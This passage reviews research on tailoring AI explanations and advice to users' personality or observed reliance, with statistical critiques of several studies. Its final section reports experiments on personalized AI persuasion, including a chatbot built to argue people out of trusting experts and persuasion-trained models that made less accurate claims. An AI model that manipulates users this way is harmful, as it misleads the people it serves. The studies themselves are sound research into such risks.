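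Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked at the explanations longer learned more (a rank correlation of 0.5), and they suggest investigating whether the attention caused the learning. The correlation adds little evidence of this because it pools students who used the two versions. Students with the personalized version both looked longer and learned more, and that difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.6 even if attention were unrelated to learning within either group.

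Students with the personalized version also rated their general understanding of the hints higher (p = 0.04). They tended to find the explanations more confusing and distracting, though these differences were not significant. The explanation ratings are not a fair comparison, because in the original version only students who chose to open an explanation could rate it.

Nobody high in either trait took part, so the study compares the two interfaces for only one of the two groups in the gain formula given earlier. If automatic opening also helps students with a high need for cognition, the program should open explanations for everyone. The earlier study gave only weak evidence that explanations harm highly conscientious students. A study of about 125 students high in both traits, split between the two versions, would have an 80% chance of detecting a harm of half a standard deviation.

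Of the nine students who never opened the explanations, three had not noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. These reasons suggest a general fix as much as a tailored one. Any student might have missed the button, and making it more visible would help the three who did.

### Reasons worded to suit the student

Hostetter, Conati and colleagues (2023), in *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent*, tailored the content of the explanation. Their tutoring program, Pyrenees, teaches probability through 12 problems. Before ten of them, the student chooses whether to solve the problem alone, solve it with the program or study a worked solution. At selected points, the program suggests a different choice.

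The researchers compared three versions. One made suggestions and gave reasons suited to the student's attitude to learning, another made suggestions without reasons, and the third never intervened.

The researchers inferred the attitudes from behaviour. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that people's choices seem to serve, to the records of 127 earlier students. This produced three types: students who learned as much as they could however long it took, students who learned a lot but spent less time, and students who spent little time and learned little. A neural network then predicted a new student's type from their work so far. It was right 67% of the time after one problem and 79% after two, so the program began tailoring its reasons at the third problem.

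One of the program's older, untailored messages recommended a worked solution as a way to learn how new rules work, and another recommended it as a way to save time. The first would presumably appeal more to a student who wants to learn everything, and the second to one who wants to finish.

Students who received tailored reasons learned significantly more than students with either of the other versions. But only they received a reason at all, and Hostetter and colleagues had no version that gave everyone the same reason, so a generic one might have worked equally well. A fourth version with untailored reasons would test this. A fifth with mismatched reasons, which told students who wanted to save time about thoroughness and vice versa, would show how much a mismatch reduces learning.

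The attitude was also not a dispositional trait. The researchers expected students to change their attitude during training, so the program predicted it again before each problem. Whether sorting people is useful depends on how often the prediction picks the more helpful message, but the 79% figure measures only how often the network agreed with the type that the first method had assigned.

### Tailored music explanations and inferred traits

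Millecamp, Conati and Verbert (2022), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, returned to the music recommender and tailored its explanations to users' need for cognition, openness and musical sophistication, the last of which is closer to knowledge than to disposition. The explanations appeared either with the recommendation or only on request, and consisted of a sentence comparing the song with the user's preferences, either alone or with graphs. According to Bahel and colleagues' summary, users low in musical sophistication preferred text alone, and users low in openness preferred the version with graphs.

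These two preferences conflict for anyone who is low in both traits. A designer who tailors to several traits needs a rule for such people, and has fewer users of each type to test it on, since splitting users into high and low on just three traits gives eight types. The results also cover only what users preferred.

Roles are simpler to tailor to, because a designer knows them without a questionnaire. Bahel and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues of a simulated AI that helps people manage a speech impairment. Patients and clinicians both saw a more detailed and a less detailed explanation. Patients preferred the less detailed one, and clinicians preferred the more detailed one. The study could find this crossover because it showed both versions to both groups, though the crossover was again only in preferences.

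Conati, Verbert and colleagues, in *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, consider it unrealistic to expect that designers can always measure traits in advance, and they report early attempts to infer them during use. In the music recommender, a program used eye movements to predict whether a person had a high or low need for cognition with 67% accuracy, but only after it had data from most of the session. In the tutoring program, predicting reading proficiency with 68% accuracy took 30 seconds of eye-tracking, and predicting conscientiousness with 85% accuracy took about two minutes of logged actions.

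In the earlier example of wary and trusting users, a system that sorted 67% of users correctly would gain about a third of a percentage point, even if need for cognition alone determined which interface suited a person. Because the system guesses so late, the gain would come only in the person's next session.

### A policy learned from 142 people

In the Harvard study, Buçinca and colleagues used an algorithm to learn which kind of help suits which people. Participants read about a fictional person and decided which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For example, Daniel was a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. One set contained pilates, tai chi and qi gong, and the other contained rope skipping, running and dancing. An expert in kinesiology had determined the right answers.

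For each question, a simulated AI could offer one of four kinds of help:

- No help.
- Explanation only: a remark such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", with no recommendation.
- Recommendation and explanation: the AI's choice together with the remark.
- On demand: the recommendation and explanation, but only if the person clicked to see them.

The algorithm's task was to learn a policy, a rule that picks one kind of help for every situation. Five features defined the situation, or state:

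| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The person's need for cognition | Low, high |
| What the right answer depends on | Intensity, goal, safety, medical condition |
| The AI's recommendation | Right, wrong |
| The person's record so far on this kind of question | Low, high (threshold 60%) |
| The person's score on three opening questions | Low, high (threshold 50%) |

That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. After each question the algorithm received a reward

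r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is the same for a later question on the same topic that the person answered without help. The designer chooses λ. At λ = 0 only accuracy now counts, and at λ = 1 only learning counts.

The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a score Q(s, a) for every kind of help a in every state s. Each recorded decision updates one score:

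Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the person's next state, α sets how far one decision can move the score, and γ sets how much future rewards count. For the accuracy policy, λ and γ were both 0. If a score is 0.50 and α is 0.1, a correct answer raises the score to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. After many updates, the score approaches the share of answers people get right with that help in that state. For the learning policy, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the algorithm also credited each choice of help with later rewards. Both finished policies pick the help with the highest score in each state.

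The data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions with randomly varied help, for a total of 3,408 decisions. These decisions were spread over 64 states and four kinds of help, which leaves about 13 per score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so scores for states where it was wrong are based on only about 7 decisions each. If people got half of those right, the standard error would be 19 percentage points. The policy's broad patterns may be real, but its choice in any single state could easily be due to chance.

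To check whether need for cognition mattered, the researchers shuffled the high and low labels among participants 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. For the learning objective, the two groups' policies differed more with the real labels than with nearly all of the shuffled ones (p = 0.002). People low in need for cognition more often got explanations only or help on demand. For the accuracy objective, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

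Both accuracy policies mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and withheld it when the AI was wrong. The low group's policy sometimes offered help on demand when the AI was wrong, but people in that group clicked to see it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% in the high group.

### Accuracy and learning with the policies

Two experiments with new participants followed. The first had 316 people and compared the accuracy policy and the learning policy with constant advice (a recommendation and explanation on every question). The second had 964 people and added three conditions: explanations only on every question, randomly chosen help, and a combined policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight. Participants given a learned policy got the version for their own level of need for cognition. The researchers had set the cut-off between the levels on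 the original 142 people, so it was not fitted to the new participants.

| Comparison | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 316 people: accuracy policy against constant advice | Better (p = 0.01) | Better (p = 0.0003) |
| Accuracy, 964 people: accuracy policy against constant advice, explanations only and random help | Better than all three | Better than all three |
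| Learning, 316 people: learning policy against constant advice | No significant difference (p = 0.80) | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| Learning, 316 people: learning policy against accuracy policy | Better (p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Learning, 964 people: all six conditions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The accuracy policy helped some people outperform the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% of questions right, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for the same group without the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

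However, the policy's inputs included whether the AI's recommendation was correct, which is information a real system does not have. Buçinca and colleagues call this simplification unrealistic and say they made it to limit confounding variables. Because there were only two sets of exercises to choose from, a system with this information could recommend the other set whenever its first choice was wrong. A real system would have only an estimate of its own uncertainty, so it would sometimes withhold good advice and show bad advice.

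Information about when the AI was wrong could explain the whole improvement in accuracy. A simpler rule could ignore need for cognition and show the recommendation only when the AI is right. If people high in need for cognition scored their usual 59% on the questions without help, they would need 81% on the rest to match the tailored policy's 75%. That seems quite possible when all the advice they see is correct.

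No comparison in either experiment isolates the effect of the trait. Constant advice, explanations only and random help do not depend on the AI's correctness, the person's knowledge or their need for cognition, so any of these three factors could account for the difference. Two more conditions would separate them. One would use a policy learned from the same data without the trait, which would have 32 states. The other would give people the policy learned for the other group. Since the two accuracy policies were so similar, neither change would probably reduce accuracy much. By the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting a 2-point advantage for the policy that uses the trait would take about 1,100 people in those two conditions alone.

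Learning is the better test of whether using the trait helps, because the trait changed the learning policy and the AI's correctness had no visible effect on which help that policy chose. In the second experiment, people shown only explanations learned at least as much as people given the tailored learning policy. They learned an estimated 0.22 standard deviations more in the low group (95% interval −0.12 to 0.55) and 0.07 more in the high group (−0.22 to 0.37). People in the high group may have learned less with their tailored policy than with random help (a difference of −0.29 standard deviations, interval −0.58 to 0.006). None of these differences is significant, but they do not support tailoring.

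The only encouraging result for learning came from the first experiment, where the low group learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy and the high group did not. A rough test of the difference between the groups, based on the published statistics, gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.15. The second experiment, which was three times as large, did not reproduce the result. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that it gave people too little practice, since it had 15 questions with help instead of 21. They may be right, and a third experiment with more practice could test this.

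In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations only than from constant advice (p = 0.04), but they also over-relied more on the AI (p = 0.04). When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but irrelevant fact, such as that running makes the most of the effort a person can exert, so people could learn the fact and still be misled by it. A designer who knows someone's need for cognition still has to decide whether to favour more learning or less over-reliance.

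In the second experiment, people's impressions again did not match their measured learning. Those with a high need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy, but the amount they actually learned did not differ significantly.

The measure of over-reliance also has limits. It is the share of wrong answers on questions where the AI was wrong and the person received some kind of help, with no answer from before the help for comparison. If a policy withholds help when the AI is wrong, those questions are left out of the count. The experiments report no matching measure of under-reliance.

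### The four studies compared

| Study | What people received | Trait used | Compared with | Was correct reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahel and colleagues | Explanations that opened automatically, and a box that discouraged early closing | Low need for cognition and low conscientiousness, from questionnaires | Explanations on request, for students with the same low traits | No: attention, learning and ratings |
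| *Knowing me, knowing you* | Explanations shown at once or on request, with or without graphs | Need for cognition, openness and musical sophistication | Other versions of the explanations | No: preferences |
| Hostetter and colleagues | Suggestions with reasons worded to suit the student | Attitude to learning, inferred from behaviour | Suggestions without reasons, and no suggestions | No: learning |
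| Buçinca and colleagues | One of four kinds of help on each question | Need for cognition, along with the AI's correctness and three other features | Constant advice, explanations only, random help, and policies with other aims | In part: over-reliance, but not under-reliance |

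## Systems that adapt to observed reliance or current trust

A system can adapt to a person's observed reliance or current trust instead of their personality. It can record what the person does with wrong advice, or ask how much they trust it at that moment. Both signals are closer than a personality score to the error the designer wants to correct, but the system can only collect them during use.

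### Over-reliance as a habit

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online workers to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with symptoms and rules that led to a medicine. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that worked but earned only half a point 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, some saw it after giving their own answer, some had no AI, and some got a random mix of the three. Over-reliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a participant's answers matched.

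In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with countdown timers in every other block. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without them. The researchers split people at the median over-reliance rate in the first half of the session and checked which group they fell into in the second half. In both experiments, the published test statistics imply that roughly 70% stayed in the same group, compared with 50% expected by chance.

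Nearly a third of people therefore changed groups within one session. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in the opening block predicted their behaviour in later blocks when the opening block had timers (p = 0.006), but not significantly when it had none (p = 0.64). Time pressure seems to have changed people's habits, so a system that measured someone when they weren't rushed might misjudge them when they were.

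Personality was a much weaker predictor of over-reliance. In the second experiment, none of the Big Five traits, need for cognition or self-rated performance under pressure was significantly related to it. The closest to significance were performance under pressure (p = 0.051), neuroticism (p = 0.07) and need for cognition (p = 0.10), each in only one of the two timing conditions. The paper reports a correlation of −0.28 for neuroticism, but with 138 people a correlation that large would have a p-value of about 0.001. The three p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.14 to 0.17 in size. The researchers note that their short questionnaires were noisy and may have hidden stronger links.

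With timers on, people took 41 seconds per puzzle with immediate advice and 55 seconds when they answered first, with similar accuracy (74% and 76%). Swaroop and colleagues then compared over-reliers with the other participants among people who received a mix of help. On hard puzzles, answering first raised over-reliers' accuracy from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate with either design and faster with immediate advice. If only accuracy matters, everyone could answer first on hard puzzles, and tailoring would just save the others time. The comparison was exploratory and probably covers only about 45 people.

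Systems that adapt by withholding some advice may make people more likely to follow the poor advice they do see. Without timers, people followed more of the poor recommendations when immediate advice appeared only sometimes than when it appeared every time.

### Tailoring after two test questions

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) then tested tailoring on people in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. In their first experiment, 147 participants answered occasional probe questions, on which the AI deliberately recommended a wrong medicine. The best probes were easy puzzles that people answered before seeing the AI's advice. Two probes, which participants reached in about six minutes, identified over-reliers with 92% accuracy.

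That figure doesn't show how well the probes predict later behaviour, although the paper's introduction describes it that way. The researchers defined over-reliers by their behaviour in the first half of the session, which included the probes. For comparison, if people's true over-reliance rates followed a beta distribution (a bell-like curve between 0 and 1) with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 25 points, two probes would put about 71% of people in the correct half.

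In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 526 participants to one of four conditions after two probes. The policy designed for over-reliers showed advice immediately when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. The policy for everyone else showed advice immediately, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, which people answered before seeing the advice. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

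| What people received | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy for their own group | +3 | +5 | +4 | 42 |
| The policy for the other group | −3 | +8 | +3 | 39 |
| Immediate advice every time | −3 | +9 | +4 | 38 |
| Random help | −10 | +9 | 0 | 44 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the policy tailored to them than with any other. The other participants were no more accurate with their tailored policy, and they took 51 seconds per puzzle with it, compared with 44 seconds with immediate advice. Across all participants, tailoring the policy led to no greater accuracy than giving everyone immediate advice.

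The table also suggests that the over-reliers' policy would work better for everyone than tailoring. It gave over-reliers +3, and it gave the other group +8 when the researchers assigned it to them as a mismatch. Giving it to everyone would therefore yield about +6 and take about 36 seconds per puzzle, both better than with tailoring. The difference between the other group's +8 and the +5 they got with their own policy could be chance, but nothing in the data indicates that the second policy was worth having.

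Both estimates overstate how well real systems would work, because the experiment treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues gave their policy the same unrealistic information.

The tailored interface may also have changed how much people relied on the AI. In the second half of the session, people whom the probes had classed as careful followed 41% of wrong recommendations under the policy tailored to them, and 18% with random help. In the first experiment, where everyone had ten minutes of mixed help before the policies began, careful people followed 22% under every policy. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that this longer period of mixed help taught them to check the AI's answers. A system that classifies people only once would miss such a change.

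### Explanations and pauses triggered by reported trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople answered 30 science questions each and doctors made 30 diagnoses each. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer and learned which answer was correct. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. In the adaptive versions, this rating determined the help they got on the next problem.

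The ratings predicted reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, but it compares averages at each level of trust, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions.

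The table shows the interventions and their effects at the moments that triggered them, counting only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The ranges cover the diagnoses and two versions of the science task.

| Trust rating | What the system did | Effect compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Argued for the AI's answer in a few sentences | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
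| Below 5 | Showed "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice | No clear benefit |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Above 8 | Made the person wait 10 seconds before the final answer | Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose |

In a further experiment, 60 people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. With adaptive explanations, under-reliance at low trust was 44% instead of 65%, and over-reliance at high trust was 42% instead of 56%. Accuracy at those moments was 68% instead of 58%.

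Unlike most research on tailoring, these experiments included groups who received the same type of explanation every time. Doctors who always saw the supporting explanation were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Counter-explanations also helped less when they appeared on every problem. These results favour adapting to trust over using one interface for everyone, but the significance tests compared the adaptive versions only with showing no explanation. No group always saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer, which would be an obvious alternative to adapting.

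Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Comparing only the low-trust moments also weakens the benefit of random assignment. If explanations restore some people's trust, those people drop out of the comparison, and those who remain may differ from the low-trust users in the other group. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so the extra time could explain part of their effect. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the "AI is thinking" delay didn't help at low trust.

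A system of this kind has to keep asking users to rate their trust. The researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the interaction, but their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with the ratings, and no method was good at detecting low or high trust. Asking for ratings did not seem to change people's decisions, which were 62% correct with the rating question and 60% without it. Telling users the correct answer after every problem is harder to do outside a laboratory, and their trust might develop differently without that feedback.

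Another approach skips estimating trust and learns directly which help works. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that does this for each person during use, choosing among forms of support such as a consensus of experts or a language model's prediction. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options, scores the results and increasingly picks what has worked in similar situations. The researchers found it useful in practice when people benefited from support across different tasks. *Adjust for Trust* objects that the method assumes a person will keep reacting to each form of support in the same way, although past experience changes their trust. The shift among careful users in the alien experiment supports that objection.

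### Groups based on how trust changes

A system could also group people by how their trust changes over a session. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 people kept a drifting circle on target while checking drone photographs for a hidden person. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each of 100 trials and was right 62% to 70% of the time. Participants could view only one task at a time, so checking the detector meant losing tracking points. After each trial, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 1.

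The researchers modelled the expected rating as

trust = (α + s·u) / (α + s·u + β + f·v),

where α and β are the good and bad experience of automation that a person brings, s and f count the detector's successes and failures so far, and u and v are the weights the person gives to a success and a failure. They then grouped people by their average trust and by how far their ratings strayed from the model.

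The 91 "Bayesian decision makers", the largest group, had fairly high trust that changed gradually with the detector's record. The 14 "oscillators" had trust ratings that swung widely. The 25 "disbelievers" had low trust throughout. With their average values, the model's predicted trust starts at 0.18, and a failure has about 15 times the weight of a success. Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the largest group. They scored 963 points in total, against the largest group's 1,082, because they tracked the circle less well and did not detect significantly more threats.

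Seven of 28 personal characteristics differed between the groups. Disbelievers were more neurotic, expected less help from automation and were less inclined to expect near-perfect performance. Oscillators were more extraverted, cheerful and imaginative, and believed more strongly in separate roles for men and women. Propensity to trust differed only marginally. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences among 28, so some of these are probably real, but none would remain significant after a simple correction for the number of tests.

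In the current version of the paper, a decision tree using the seven characteristics put 70% of people in the right group, slightly below the 73.1% mentioned earlier. Placing everyone in the largest group would also be right for 70%. The tree identified some disbelievers and oscillators, whereas that rule would miss them all. However, Chung and Yang chose the seven characteristics using data from all 130 people, including those on whom they later tested the tree, which tends to inflate accuracy. They also did not test whether the groups need different interfaces.

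### A testbed that compares trust with trustworthiness

High trust is a problem only if the system doesn't deserve it. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that uses one score to estimate the user's trust and another to estimate how trustworthy the system is. The trust score, from 0 to 1, gives about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepts the chatbot's output and 15% to the user's ratings. When the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold, the chatbot shows a warning and prompts its language model to respond differently.

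An observer supplies the evidence for the second score by marking an event as a good or bad sign and entering its severity, so the score reflects the observer's judgement rather than the accuracy of the answers. Under the published formulas, one good sign alone gives a score between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the severity. The score starts from a general benchmark before the observer marks anything, so the first comparison may have little to do with the user's task.

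Ding and colleagues logged 144 steps in 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law to see how the design behaves when it runs. They did not test whether it improves decisions. Stricter thresholds for riskier situations did not make the system's reactions depend on risk as intended. The design also responded to over-trust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases where they were tried.

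Even a narrow gap would not guarantee good reliance, since a user can accept the right share of advice but follow the wrong pieces. Ding and colleagues draw the related lesson that the system should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

### Traits and observed behaviour compared

Behaviour predicts over-reliance better than traits do. In the alien experiments, behaviour in the first half of a session correctly classified roughly 70% of people for the second half. In the earlier example of wary and trusting users, that accuracy would gain half a percentage point over the best single interface. The exact p-values for traits in the 2025 experiments imply correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. Correlations that weak would classify 52% to 56% of people correctly, below the 60% that tailoring needs to break even.

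The traits associated with over-reliance also differed between those two experiments. In the first, over-reliers had lower need for cognition and lower openness. In the second, neither difference was significant, but over-reliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less open-minded in their thinking. Open-minded thinking may be the most promising trait because its p-value was below 0.001, though a correlation of only about 0.14 would be enough to produce that p-value.

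A questionnaire is more useful than behaviour before the first decision, when the system has not yet observed any. Useful behaviour can also accumulate slowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* points out that cases where the user's first answer agrees with the advice reveal nothing about reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, laypeople working alone were right 67% of the time, and the better of the two simulated AIs was right 71% of the time. If the laypeople's errors were independent of the AI's, only about two of the first ten problems would combine a right first answer with wrong advice.

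As a system improves, it takes longer to observe how a user responds to wrong advice. A user sees ten wrong pieces of advice in about 200 cases if the system is right 95% of the time, compared with about 33 cases if it is right 70% of the time. Someone who follows 60% of wrong advice also makes fewer of these errors with the more accurate system, 3 per 100 cases instead of 18. A designer who updates the system therefore needs a new estimate of its accuracy, however much they know about the user. The user's habit may also change, and the designer would need new observations to detect that.

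The system must also find out which advice was wrong. In a clinic, the answer may arrive weeks later or never. Probes solve this by planting errors, much as managers test airport screeners by planting items in baggage, but planted errors take up time and could do harm if someone acted on them. Using old cases with known answers would be safer. A system that relies on trust ratings doesn't need to know which advice was wrong, but it can't tell from a high rating alone whether the trust is deserved. Storing people's mistakes also raises privacy objections.

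### A trait as a starting estimate

A designer could combine traits and behaviour by basing the initial estimate on a trait and then correcting it as the user's behaviour is observed. Chung and Yang's trust model already works similarly, but it starts from other users' data instead of traits, then adjusts to each person's ratings after every trial.

The same can be done with over-reliance. Suppose again that people's rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the person has followed k of n wrong pieces of advice, the best estimate of their rate is

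estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + n),

where a and b are both 1.5 for someone about whom the system knows nothing else. Now suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with over-reliance, slightly more than the exact p-values above imply, and a person scores one standard deviation above average on it. Their starting estimate rises to 55%, and a and b become about 1.7 and 1.4.

| Wrong advice seen so far | Estimate without the trait | Estimate with the trait |
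|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| One piece, followed | 63% | 66% |
| Two pieces, both followed | 70% | 73% |
| Two pieces, both rejected | 30% | 34% |
| Ten pieces, seven followed | 65% | 66% |

One observed mistake changes the estimate by 13 points, more than twice as much as the trait does. After ten pieces of wrong advice, the trait changes the estimate by about one point. The trait would matter for longer if it were more strongly linked to over-reliance or if wrong advice were rare.

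The 2025 experiment offers a small test of the combination. Adding need for cognition and openness to the two probes left sorting accuracy at 92%. A questionnaire could therefore have helped only in the roughly six minutes before the second probe, and the weak correlations suggest it would have helped little even then.

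## Experiments on personalized persuasion and conversational style

Information that helps a designer correct a user's errors could also help a system persuade that user to accept wrong advice. Researchers have tried personalizing persuasive messages with four kinds of information: personality, demographics such as age and income, opinions the person has stated, and background such as an occupation or hobby. Some experiments found that personalization made messages clearly more persuasive, while others found almost no effect. The results differ partly because the experiments compared personalized messages with different alternatives.

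### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known field test is reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers target users by personality at the time, so the researchers used Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interesting. From a database of millions of users' Likes and scores on a 100-item personality test, they picked ten Likes whose fans were especially extraverted on average, such as "Making People Laugh", and ten whose fans were especially introverted, such as "Stargate".

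They then advertised a beauty retailer to about 3 million women associated with those Likes, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. The table shows purchases per 100,000 women reached.

| | Ad for introverts | Ad for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted audience | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted audience | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Matching the ad to the audience raised the odds of a purchase by 54% (95% interval 25% to 90%) but made no difference to clicks. Matched ads produced about five more purchases per 100,000 women than mismatched ads.

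As with interfaces, it is fairer to compare matching with the best single version. With audiences of equal size, showing everyone the introverts' ad would have produced 13.6 purchases per 100,000, while matching would have produced 15.1, a gain of 11%. The gain depends entirely on extraverted women preferring the extraverts' ad, and a rough test of that preference gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the ad written for them and 0.41% after seeing the other ad. Among people high in openness, the figures were 0.48% and 0.54%. The interaction between ad and openness was significant, but matching ads to openness had no advantage over showing everyone the ad for people low in openness. Showing everyone that ad would have produced installs from about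 0.67% of those reached, compared with 0.63% for matching.

The third experiment used an audience already known to be introverted. An ad suggesting a puzzle "to wind down with" led 0.37% of people to install a game, compared with 0.32% for the company's usual ad, which promised intense action. No extraverted audience saw the two ads, so the calmer one may have been more effective regardless of personality. Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that its general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference.

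They consider their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single Like, and a fuller profile would presumably sort people better. However, they chose the most extreme Likes, and less extreme users might respond less to matching.

### The dispute over who saw which ad

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that factors linked to both the targeting and the purchases could explain the results. Their main concern was Facebook's delivery algorithm, which determines who within the advertiser's chosen audience sees each ad.

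Suppose the introverted audience contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000, and other women, who buy at a rate of 5, and that neither rate depends on which ad they see. If keen shoppers make up 70% of the women who see the introverts' ad and 30% of those who see the extraverts' ad, the ads will produce 15.5 and 9.5 purchases per 100,000. These figures are similar to the real ones, although the two ads in the example are equally persuasive.

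The algorithm could reproduce the whole table only if it also favoured the extraverts' ad in the extraverted audience. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original team agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies, but thought an algorithm was unlikely to have produced this pattern because it would hardly create matching effects consistently across several studies with different methods.

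The results are less consistent than that argument implies, because only one of the two audiences for the crossword app preferred the ad written for it. The platform also didn't split the audience evenly between the ads. Among people low in openness, the ad written for them reached 18,210 and the other reached 8,926. Differences in spending could explain this gap, and it doesn't prove that the two ads reached different kinds of people.

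Facebook later introduced tools for randomized comparisons of ads, and the original team encouraged others to use them to repeat the work. However, these tools may not provide a valid comparison, which requires a similar mix of people to see each ad. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that platforms can still deliver each ad to its own optimized mix of users during such experiments.

### What a profile adds to a political conversation

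Conversations with chatbots allow cleaner tests because researchers can randomly choose which chatbots receive a profile. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated political and social questions online against either another person or GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Some opponents received the participant's demographic details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards the opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent (95% interval 26% to 161%).

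That comparison combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of the profile. Without the details, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people, but that result alone doesn't show that the details made the difference.

Also in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues published a study of political persuasion with about 77,000 participants. Giving chatbots personal information about the participants increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. These more effective methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

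Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, point out that other studies may have credited personalization with effects that had other causes. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which a chatbot adapted its answers to participants' stated political preferences, and a post hoc analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose answers were not personalized, and found no significant difference between the personalized and non-personalized groups. Costello and colleagues used personalized conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Everyone in the treatment group had a personalized conversation, so the result does not show how much personalization helped.

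### An assistant that argues against experts

Participants in political studies usually have opinions already. To study decisions on which people had none, Yazan and colleagues invented a city called Harborview that was planning a flood barrier. Their 407 British participants read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants then said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

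They then talked to an assistant based on the language model GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but for half of the participants it explained them with analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies. Independently of this, half got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis, and half got a neutral one. Afterwards, everyone decided again.

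| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral, untailored assistant was the most persuasive. With a neutral tone, tailoring reduced the fall in confidence by 7.6 points after adjustment for traits and experience with AI (p = 0.025). With a warm tone, it increased the fall by 4.1 points, which was not significant. Averaged over both tones, the estimated effect of tailoring on the fall was −1.7 points (95% interval −6.4 to 2.9), so a small persuasive benefit remains possible.

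Neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed decisions. Across both tones, 55% of people who initially approved switched after tailored explanations and 59% after untailored ones. The 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −15 to +8 percentage points, so tailoring could have had a moderate effect on reliance in either direction.

The assistant seems to have influenced people even without tailoring. Across all four versions, 57% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it afterwards, while fewer than 10% switched the other way. The study had no group that decided twice without an assistant, so some people may have changed their minds simply because they had a second chance. The decision also had no correct answer, so the switches can't be counted as over-reliance.

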